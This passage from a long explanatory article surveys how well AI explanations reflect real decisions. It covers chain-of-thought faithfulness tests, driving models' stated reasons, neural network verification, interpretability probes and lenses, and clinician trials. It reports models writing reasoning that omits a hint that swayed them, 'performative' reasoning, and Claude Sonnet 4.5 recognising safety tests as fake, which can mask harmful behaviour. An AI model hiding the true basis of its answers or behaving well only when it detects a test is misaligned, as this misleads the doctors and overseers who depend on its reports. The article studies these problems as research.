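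Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the texts were incomplete. This is their weakest argument, because the formula's result can never fall as k grows. If 4 of 20 texts mention the hint, a single text has a 20% chance of doing so, but a selection of 16 has a 99.98% chance of including at least one that does. The other 16 texts still omit the hint, and a doctor normally reads only one text. The language model that detected the mentions was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the texts it flagged mentioned the hint, and it found only 31% of the texts that did mention it. Its false alarms would accumulate over repeated attempts and also push the curve up. The three-dots test is more reliable, because the researchers repeated it on texts without any hint words and reached the same conclusion.

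Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the text. The researchers combine prompts and texts that did not originally belong together. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Prompt | Chain of thought | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
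| With the hint | Written without the hint | 30% |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 45% |

The direct effect is 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points. The indirect effect is 45 − 10 = 35 points, even though the text that produces it never mentions the hint. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and sometimes larger than the direct effect. The researchers also found indirect effects in two larger models, but not always in the same direction. In Qwen-3-32B, the text made the hinted answer less likely when the hint was in formatting tags.

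These results show that a text which omits the hint is not always written to justify an answer the model has already chosen, but it can still be a poor explanation. A model can write a one-sided case for pneumonia because of the professor's opinion and then choose pneumonia because of what it has written. A doctor who reads that text is misled about why the model considered pneumonia in the first place.

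Much of the dispute is therefore about definitions. The pneumonia text is unfaithful under Barez and colleagues' definition, which includes completeness, but may be faithful under Zaman and Srivastava's, which treats completeness as a separate property. Experiments can't settle which definition is right, but an assessor who needs to know about every important influence has to ask for completeness under either one. Differing definitions also partly explain the disagreement between the phrase search and Claude Sonnet 4.

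Other questions are factual, and researchers can test them. One is how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning, which evidently differs between models and types of hint. Another is whether better models write more faithful reasoning. Some researchers expect them to, but Barez and colleagues cite evidence that larger models can be less faithful, and Young found hardly any relation between faithfulness and model size.

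### Tasks that need the text

Sydney Von Arx and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, argued in 2025 that a chain of thought can be informative even when it isn't strictly faithful, especially when the model can't do the task without it. A network performs a limited amount of computation for each token, so for a long calculation it may have to write down intermediate results and use them in later steps.

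Suppose the professor's hint is a ten-step calculation whose result is the number of an option. A model that can't do the calculation in one go has to write it out to follow the hint, so a reader will see it. If the hint simply names option B, the model can easily follow it without mentioning it. Most hint tests use hints of this easier kind, so their results may be weak evidence about long and difficult reasoning.

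Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought can be a necessary part of the computation on hard tasks, and recommend testing this task by task. They also point out that even meaningless text can help by giving the network more steps in which to compute. In one experiment, suitably trained models solved problems they had previously failed when researchers added filler such as dots. Better answers with a chain of thought therefore don't prove that the model followed the reasons in it.

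Safety assessors can run a simple check by having the model answer the same cases with and without written reasoning. If it recognises sepsis equally well without the reasoning, they cannot trust the reasoning on the grounds that the model needs it. If accuracy falls sharply, the answers depend partly on the reasoning, and assessors can then corrupt individual steps to find out which ones matter.

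An unfaithful chain of reasoning can also be useful as an argument. If a model recommends a scan and cites a guideline, a doctor can look up the guideline and decide whether it applies to the patient, however the model arrived at the recommendation. The doctor can verify the advice this way but does not learn how the model will treat the next patient.

### Reliance on the text in safety-critical research

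To find out how often researchers rely on a model's written reasoning as an explanation, Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 preprints from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mentioned chain of thought. They used GPT-4o to sort the papers by the role the reasoning played in their claims. In 217 papers, a central claim depended on the reasoning being a faithful account of the model's computation. For example, a team might diagnose a model's errors by reading its reasoning. In 31 of these papers, the claim concerned safety or readiness for use. Another 152 papers presented the reasoning to people as an explanation but didn't rest their main results on it.

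The share was higher in fields where errors can injure people, at 40% of papers on medical AI (14 of 35) and 38% of papers on autonomous systems (14 of 37). These samples are small, and the medical figure is compatible with a true share of about 26% to 56%. The survey covers only papers about chain of thought, so it doesn't show how common such claims are in medical AI as a whole. It also doesn't show that the texts in these papers were unfaithful. But the experiments by Turpin and Lanham appeared before any of the surveyed papers, and the share of papers that relied on the text did not fall over the period.

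### Driving models that write reasons

Some driving systems now write a reason for each manoeuvre. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes text, and produces a path for the next few seconds. Nvidia's Alpamayo models write a single sentence, for instance that the car will move slightly to the right because a stopped truck is blocking the left side of the lane. A separate component then generates the path, using the internal state of the language part. The sentence would be useful to an accident investigator if it gave the real reason for the manoeuvre.

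Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this on two Alpamayo models and two others, AutoVLA and ORION. They kept the images the same, edited the model's text and measured how far the path moved. They then subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording. For scale, they expressed the rest as a share of the change that occurred when they blanked out the cameras:

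| Model | Text deleted | Decision taken from another scene | Decision negated | Decision rewritten as a different one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 4% | 1% | 10% |
| ORION | 7% | 1% | 4% | −1% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 2% | 3% | 15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 14% | 18% | 19% |

The figures for ORION come from a different set of scenes than the others. AutoVLA's path changed more when its text was removed than when the text gave the wrong decision, so the presence of text seems to affect the path much more than what the text means. Alpamayo-1.5's path, by contrast, responded to a false decision but hardly changed when there was no text, so the model evidently doesn't need the text to plan a path. METR's argument therefore offers little reassurance here.

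A small response to false text isn't a driving fault. If somebody changed "stop for the pedestrian" to "the path is clear", a safe car would still stop, because its cameras show the pedestrian. But a sentence with so little influence on the path can't be the main reason for it. The percentages also don't show how far the path should have moved, since blanking the cameras is a much more drastic change than a slight move within a lane.

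Manalu and colleagues also compared the models' unedited sentences with their own paths. They took the scenes in which the text announced a move to the left or right and checked on which side the path ended:

| Model | Paths that ended on the stated side |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, first set of scenes | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, second set of scenes | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) |
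| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) |

Alpamayo's sentences predicted the side on which the car's path ended about as well as a coin toss would have. However, the test may count accurate sentences about small movements as wrong. If a car moves half a metre left within its lane while the road bends right, its path can end on the right even though the sentence correctly described a move to the left. Comparing the path with the centre of the lane would avoid this problem.

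Agreement between a model's sentences and its paths isn't enough to show that the sentences influence the paths. AutoVLA's sentences matched its paths about nine times out of ten, but changing the meaning of the sentences had little effect on the paths. Both probably follow from the same inputs, which include a driving instruction. A sentence can then predict the manoeuvre without being a cause of it, and the two may not match in an unusual situation, when an investigator would need the sentence most.

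In a further test, the researchers erased the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images. The new sentences no longer mentioned the object, which suggests that the models' reasons depend on what the cameras show. But the new path didn't always match the new sentence. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its stated move from right to left while its path stayed about the same.

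*CausalDriveBench* (2026) similarly reports that contradictory reasons, such as emergency braking and hard acceleration, produced nearly identical paths in the same scene as long as the model had either its camera images or its motion history. It concludes that current driving models produce their language in parallel with the path rather than as a step towards it. This conclusion is too strong for Alpamayo-1.5, whose path moved noticeably when Manalu and colleagues rewrote its decisions, but it describes ORION fairly well.

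Training may strengthen the link between stated reasons and actions. According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), Nvidia's method for Alpamayo-R1 includes a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards agreement between the two. Manalu and colleagues describe the R1 model they tested as trained without reinforcement learning, and Alpamayo-1.5 as trained with it. The newer model responded more consistently to changes in meaning, but its sentences were no better at predicting its direction. A reward makes agreement more likely but can't guarantee it, and *Commit2Drive* notes that guarantees have so far come mainly from rule-based software outside the planning model. Such software could compare each stated manoeuvre with the planned path and reject the path if they conflict. This would ensure that the two agree, but not that the stated reason is the real one.

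## Analysing the network itself

Researchers who have a network's weights can examine it without relying on its answers or on what it writes about itself. Some use the weights to prove that the network never gives a particular answer in a defined range of situations. Others measure its internal activity as it runs and try to identify the steps that lead to an answer.

### How a verifier proves something about a network

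Much of the work on proofs began with ACAS Xu, a system that issues turn advisories to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its developers stored the advisories in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. They explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible advisories ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn left or right), and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

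Earlier certification methods included 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the inputs vary continuously, so simulations can't rule out a bad advisory somewhere between the tested values. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program, called a verifier, that can rule this out. The user specifies a region of inputs and a forbidden output, and the verifier either finds an input in the region that produces that output or proves that there is none.

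Here is an invented network with one input and two units:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

output = a + b

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the output must never exceed 1.2. A verifier can start by working out that units a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum, the output, lies between 0 and 2. That range is too wide to prove the limit, because it allows both units to reach 1 at once, which can't happen. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, b is 0 and the output is x. If x is negative, a is 0 and the output is −x. These cases cover every input, and the output is at most 1 in both, so it never exceeds 1.2.

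Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, so checking every combination of cases would mean 2³⁰⁰ checks, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids nearly all of these. It treats the network as a set of equations and adjusts a trial solution step by step, letting some units temporarily break the max(0, …) rule and then repairing them. It splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that after Reluplex had split about 10% of the units, the remaining ranges often determined the state of all the others.

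### What Reluplex found in ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on most of the networks and some on only one:

| Property | Checks | Proved | Violated | No result in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" never gets the worst score in that situation | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
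| The advice is never "clear of conflict" if the intruder is close and directly ahead (two properties) | 84 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| The network gives the expected advisory in a particular region (four properties) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The network never advises a strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After "weak left", with large vertical separation, the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

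The 41 proofs in the first row took about four and a half days of computing time. The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be acceptable because the engineers' expectation was wrong. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so they may advise a turn even when the intruder is far away.

The violation in the last row was a real fault, as Reluplex produced an input for which the network's output contradicted the table it was supposed to replace. Simulations had already suggested a discrepancy there, and the developers planned to retrain the network. A verifier is especially useful in such cases because it supplies an exact input that engineers can run through the network themselves.

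### A proof is only as good as its specification

A correct proof can have little practical value, as one of the properties proved by Katz and colleagues shows. The property concerns an intruder flying towards the aircraft from 1,500 to 1,800 feet directly ahead. The aircraft's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960, so the distance between them shrinks by at least 1,940 feet per second and they will meet in less than a second. The proof guarantees that all 42 networks tested will advise a turn, but even a strong turn changes the heading by only 3 degrees per second, so it would come too late if the aircraft were at the same altitude.

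Avoiding a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this by working backwards from near-collisions, in which two aircraft at the same altitude are less than 500 feet apart. They calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, ran the networks to see whether they would have issued the command that led to the near-collision, and repeated this second by second. If the steps led back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, a distance at which the system isn't yet active, the system had allowed a safe situation to become a near-collision.

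To keep the number of situations finite, Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid. When they couldn't prove the rounded system safe, they made the grid finer until they found collisions in the original system as well. They generously assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory at once, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. When they limited the aircraft's speed more tightly, they could prove the rounded system safe.

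The 2017 proofs are still valid, because they never covered collisions. They also don't explain why the network gives any particular advisory. The search behind the first property alone involved more than 1.5 million splits, and listing them would explain a particular turn no better than listing the network's multiplications. An accident investigator could still use a proof to rule out the network as the source of a fault. If the recorded inputs lie in a region where the network provably never advises "clear of conflict", but the aircraft received that advice, the fault must lie elsewhere, such as in the software around the network.

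Specifications are harder to write for cameras. Nobody can define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, for the same reason that engineers can't refine "recognise pedestrians" into low-level requirements. Researchers therefore often prove local robustness, which means that, for one chosen example, changing each input by up to a small amount δ doesn't alter the network's answer. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a post, the proof only shows that it will make the same mistake on nearly identical images. The proof also doesn't cover rain or a different coat, which would change the pixels by far more than a typical δ.

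One way around this is to let a second network define the images. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a test in which a generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a stated distance, and another network estimates that distance from the image. A verifier then checks whether the estimate stays close to the stated distance across a range of distances and surroundings. This is closer to what a driver cares about than a test of small changes to pixels, but the proof covers only scenes the generator can draw.

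### How far verification reaches

Verifiers have improved since 2017, and an annual competition compares them on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. The 2025 competition included networks of very different sizes:

| Network | Parameters (weights and constants) | What the verifiers had to check |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu networks | 13,000 each | The ten properties from 2017 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Whether the answer stays the same when every input value changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
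| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Whether the answer stays the same after changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

These are the sizes of the networks the organisers set as problems, and any given tool may not have solved them all. Size alone is also a poor guide to difficulty, since changing one pixel of an image leaves far fewer possibilities to check than changing all of them. Transformers are hard to verify, so their designers kept them small by reducing the number of layers. The resulting networks classified only about 60% of unaltered test images correctly, so a proof that their answers are stable would be of little use to somebody who needs correct answers.

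*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 competing tools but still describes the verification of neural networks as an open problem. Two of the language models in Young's hint tests each have 32 billion weights, over 200 times as many as VGG16. Even with a fast enough verifier, somebody would have to specify what advice every possible patient record should lead to.

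Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition gives 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, but the organisers often don't know the right answer in advance. Some problems therefore contain deliberately hidden violations, so a tool that reports a proof for one of them probably has a bug.

Rounding causes a subtler problem, because proofs usually concern exact numbers and computers round after nearly every step. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards didn't guarantee a correct result. Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting violations that slightly exceeded the stated limits, so in principle two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. The 2026 rules require a violation to lie exactly within the input limits, but Ladner and colleagues note that the result in very close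 cases can still depend on the software that runs the network. A margin between the proved limit and the dangerous value would reduce this risk.

### Tracing an answer through a language model

Proofs do not show how a network reaches its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. One of their examples is the sum 36 + 59.

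"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the rough size of the result, and another works out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit is 5. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, for example, only 95 fits both. But when asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

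The model's explanation of how it adds is plausible and describes a correct method, but it doesn't match the computation the researchers traced. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from texts written by people, but learned to add by being trained to produce correct results. The model gave this explanation after answering, so the example doesn't show that reasoning written before an answer is equally unfaithful.

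The researchers used an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal steps behind one answer. They can't simply draw the network's own units, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. They therefore build it in stages:

1. They train a replacement model that approximately reproduces the network's internal activity with 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time.
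2. They look at texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "Texas".
3. For a given prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the answer.
4. They remove weak connections and group similar features by hand.

A graph includes steps between the input and the output, which the Shapley values of a patient's pulse and temperature do not. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". It also contains a path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses "Texas".

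### Checking a graph by intervention

A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers have to test it on the original network. They suppressed the "Texas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the "Dallas" features instead, it named other state capitals. These results are good evidence that the model uses an internal step for the state, because substituting a different state produced that state's capital.

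Some of these checks are stronger than others. Lindsey and colleagues point out that their procedure automatically produces some of the predicted effects on other features, so they put the most weight on changes in the model's final output. They also suppress features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value. This can show that a step is able to change the answer, but it doesn't measure how much the step normally contributes.

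Even a graph that passes leaves most of the computation unexplained. The replacement model's errors appear in the graph as nodes that nobody can interpret. The graph also doesn't explain the network's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. In a hospital, a method with that success rate would leave most decisions without a usable trace, and difficult decisions might be overrepresented among them.

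### Probes and answers settled early

Researchers can study many answers with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a simple fact from a model's internal activity. To build one, they record the activity while the model answers many questions, then train the classifier to predict, for instance, which option the model will choose. They can then apply the probe when the model is partway through a new answer.

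Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes in *Reasoning Theater* to find out when reasoning models settle on an answer. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall of facts, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions that need several steps. A probe applied to one token at a time did little better than guessing, so they used one that learns which tokens so far matter most and combines their activity.

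The researchers compared the probe with two other methods at many points in each chain of thought. In the first, forced answering, they cut the text short as Lanham and colleagues had done. In the second, they gave the same partial text to another language model, the monitor, and asked it whether the text had indicated an answer yet.

On the easier questions, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice with high accuracy from the start, long before the monitor could find it in the text. On the harder questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured how differently the accuracy of the probe and of the monitor rose as the text grew longer, where 0 means that they rose at the same rate:

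| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On hard questions, DeepSeek-R1's text matched its internal progress toward an answer almost exactly. GPT-OSS-120B still showed a considerable gap between the two, so difficulty alone doesn't guarantee that a model's text shows its answer as soon as the model has settled on it.

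In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1 to the easier questions, the probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end. In one of these responses, the model wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through all four options three times, although the probe had identified the model's final choice from the start. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. In a question about the programming language Python, by contrast, the probe's prediction changed when the text mentioned a difference between two versions of the language.

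"Performative" may be too strong for some of these cases. A doctor who suspects pneumonia at first sight and then checks other explanations isn't pretending to think, even if the diagnosis stays the same. The Python example shows that checking can sometimes change the answer. Expressions of doubt and sudden realisations were less than half as common per step in the consistently confident responses, which suggests that they often reflect real uncertainty. But the team found that such remarks did not consistently come before or after changes in the probe's prediction.

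A probe also shows only that a network contains information, and the network may not be using it. The forced answers help here because they come from the model itself. Another test also helps. The researchers stopped the reasoning once the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer. On the easier questions, this kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. On the harder ones, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and used half the tokens. Much of the text therefore did little to improve the answers, even on hard questions.

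This supports METR's argument that written reasoning is more informative when a model needs it. In smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, the answer was also harder to predict at the start, and the gap between probe and text was smaller.

### Concepts a model could put into words

A probe can find only what researchers have trained it to look for. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a more open-ended method at Anthropic, called the Jacobian lens. It turns the activity at one layer of a language model into a ranked list of words that this activity makes the model more likely to write, either next or later:

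lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the activity at that layer, as a list of numbers. J is the average effect of a small change in h on the final layer, measured over 1,000 texts, and W is the table the model uses to convert activity into word scores. The other two functions only rescale the numbers. Averaging over many texts picks out concepts that could generally appear in the model's output, including ones absent from the current text.

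When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In other cases it showed that the model had detected a bug in code or possible planted instructions in search results. When the researchers suppressed this part of the model's activity, it still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. The model therefore seems to use these concepts, at least for harder tasks.

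During some safety evaluations, the lens also listed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. Removing those concepts sometimes led to harmful behaviour that had not appeared in the evaluation. Behavioural tests may therefore overstate how safely a model behaves in use.

A list of words is a very incomplete trace of a decision. If the lens shows "cough", "pneumonia" and "professor" while a model considers a patient, a doctor can't tell whether "cough" or "professor" led to the diagnosis. In a hint test, researchers could remove the "professor" concept and see whether the answer changes. The lens also misses many concepts that take more than one token to write, its lists are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers, and it can't show most of the network's activity. *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging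 Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, but the main findings come from a company studying its own models.

### Use in real safety assessments

No regulator appears to have approved a product because of a proof about a neural network or a measurement of its internal features. The ACAS Xu networks were an early prototype. For the verification competition, Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Verifiers had to check, for example, that small changes in the sensor readings don't change the estimate too much. The company contributed the networks because aviation authorities will want this kind of evidence for future products.

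Proofs seem closest to practical use for small networks like these, whose inputs are physical quantities with known ranges. With such inputs, an assessor can discuss with engineers whether the specification covers the real hazards. The original ACAS Xu properties did not cover them.

Developers already use internal measurements in their assessments. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens in alignment evaluations, which look for harmful tendencies in a model. They also tried it on two models trained to misbehave. The lens listed "secretly" and "trick" for the model that tended to write malicious code. Testing on deliberately introduced faults is useful because the right answer is known, but two models are far too few to estimate how often the lens would miss a fault. A hospital that wanted to use a probe or lens as a warning system would need to know its sensitivity and false alarm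 rate, measured on many cases, as it would for a sepsis alert.

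## Experiments with people who read the traces

Most people who receive a trace cannot examine the network behind it. A doctor sees an answer with a heatmap or a paragraph of reasons and must decide whether to accept the answer. The trace is useful if it leads her to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Researchers can measure this by giving traces to doctors and counting their mistakes.

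### How to test whether a trace helps

An experiment on whether explanations improve people's accuracy needs three conditions: no AI, the AI's answers alone, and the answers with explanations. Without the second condition, it can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the answers. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans under all three conditions, always in that order. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when a SmoothGrad heatmap was added. The last increase was not statistically significant, so nearly all the benefit came from the prediction, although seeing each scan again may also have helped.

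Some of the AI's answers in these experiments must be wrong, because otherwise an explanation that persuaded people to accept everything would look excellent. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a study that used only correct advice, so it could not detect whether explanations led people to accept wrong answers. An AI system with 95% accuracy makes about one mistake in 20 cases, which is too few to study, so researchers often insert errors on purpose.

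These experiments test for automation bias. *Trust or Verify?*, the registration of one such trial, defines it as the tendency to over-rely on technological suggestions. For example, a doctor might drop a correct diagnosis because the software suggests a wrong one. People can also rely on AI too little. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own.

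Whether explanations help overall depends on a, the share of the AI's answers that are right:

average effect = a × (gain when the AI is right) − (1 − a) × (loss when the AI is wrong)

If explanations raise people's accuracy by 5 percentage points when the AI is right and lower it by 15 when the AI is wrong, they help on average only if the AI is right more than 75% of the time. An experiment where the AI is wrong in half the cases therefore shows how vulnerable people are to wrong advice, but not how accurate they would be with a system that is usually right.

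### Heatmaps from a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested heatmaps with deliberately biased models. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states assessed nine written cases of sudden breathing failure, judging how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes of each. Two cases came without AI, to establish each person's baseline. According to *The Hospitalist*, 226 clinicians were randomly assigned to see predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

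Accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above the baseline with the standard model and its explanations. It was 11.3 points below the baseline with biased predictions, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce this drop.

Even a faithful trace is useless to someone who can't interpret it. Suppose a biased model reports pneumonia whenever an X-ray seems to show an old person. A heatmap that highlights the bones could reveal this, but only to a clinician who questions why bones would matter in diagnosing pneumonia. Jabbour made a similar point in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, calling for tools that explain a model's decisions in a way clinicians can understand.

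### Written reasons

Written reasons are easier to understand than heatmaps. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description and at least one scan. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

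| Output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Five ranked diagnoses with reasons | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | +12.2 points | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations from GPT-4 did 7.2 percentage points better than those who saw short answers (interval 0.3 to 14.2). GPT-4 was also right in 16 of the 20 cases when it explained its steps and in 15 when it gave a short answer, so radiologists who copied its answers would have done 5 points better with the step-by-step version without reading any reasons. The short answers could also contain some reasoning, so the experiment partly compared long explanations with brief ones.

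When the researchers adjusted for decision time and text length, the advantage of step-by-step explanations over no AI fell to 4.6 points (1.0 to 8.1). This adjustment may remove some of the real benefit, because following an argument takes time. The experiment is still reasonable evidence that such explanations help radiologists, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

This is not evidence that the explanations were faithful. In the paper's printed example, about a woman with an eye tumour, GPT-4 names the diagnosis first and then gives its reasons, so it had committed to an answer before writing them. The diagnosis was correct, but one of the reasons is headed "Pathological Confirmation" even though the case description says only that surgeons removed the eye to obtain tissue, not what the tissue showed.

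*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* also reports that the ranked list made people more likely to follow wrong suggestions. This is surprising because doctors use such lists themselves to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial, registered as *Trust or Verify?*, that measured the effect of errors more directly. In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

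Blinded reviewers gave the doctors with sound advice an average score of 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the doctors with flawed advice did not avoid it. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It also didn't vary the explanations, so it can't show how much they contributed to the harm.

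### Answers with citations

A citation gives the reader something outside the model to check. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw the system's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

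How they responded to the advice depended strongly on whether they thought a source supported it:

| Situation | Good response | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first | Switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, physician right at first | Kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

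It is sensible to rely on answers that have a supporting source. When most of the physicians who rated a question found one, the system was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But this rule does not protect physicians when a source appears to support a wrong answer. In that situation, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

There were only 23 of those cases, and the 95% interval for the 35% runs from 17% to 53%. The researchers also didn't randomise which answers seemed supported, so a physician who already found a wrong answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously, despite instructions to rate them independently of the answer. Nobody saw the answers without sources, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the overall gain came from the citations.

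### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

Experiments use written cases, in which no patient can be hurt. But *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined advice given during real visits to 16 clinics in Kenya between July and September 2024. Most staff were clinical officers, who are licensed to diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. They could click a button in the patient's record to send the visit's data to GPT-4o, which returned several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, tests, treatment and gaps in the examination. The system did not look up documents to support its advice, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026).

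Trained physicians reviewed 1,469 of these visits and found actively harmful recommendations in 115, or 7.8%. In 67 of the 115, the harmful advice appeared in the final record. Clinicians seemed to have adopted it fully in 25 of these cases and partly in 42. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result.

The 67 cases are 58% of the harmful recommendations, with a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 67%. Agweyu and colleagues contrast this with 22% for beneficial advice and conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance. But the comparison may not show this, because the same behavior can be counted differently depending on what the AI advised. For example, a clinician might prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic and change nothing after seeing the AI's response. If the AI approved, the reviewers may find harmful advice in the final record, whereas if it objected,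 they find that the clinician ignored good advice.

This probably happened often, since clinicians made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of the visits. A later check found that most of the 37 cases rated as major safety concerns involved omissions, such as approving a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. The 67 cases therefore show that clinicians often failed to stop harmful advice, but not that the text persuaded them in every case. The study had no comparison group without AI, and one reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns.

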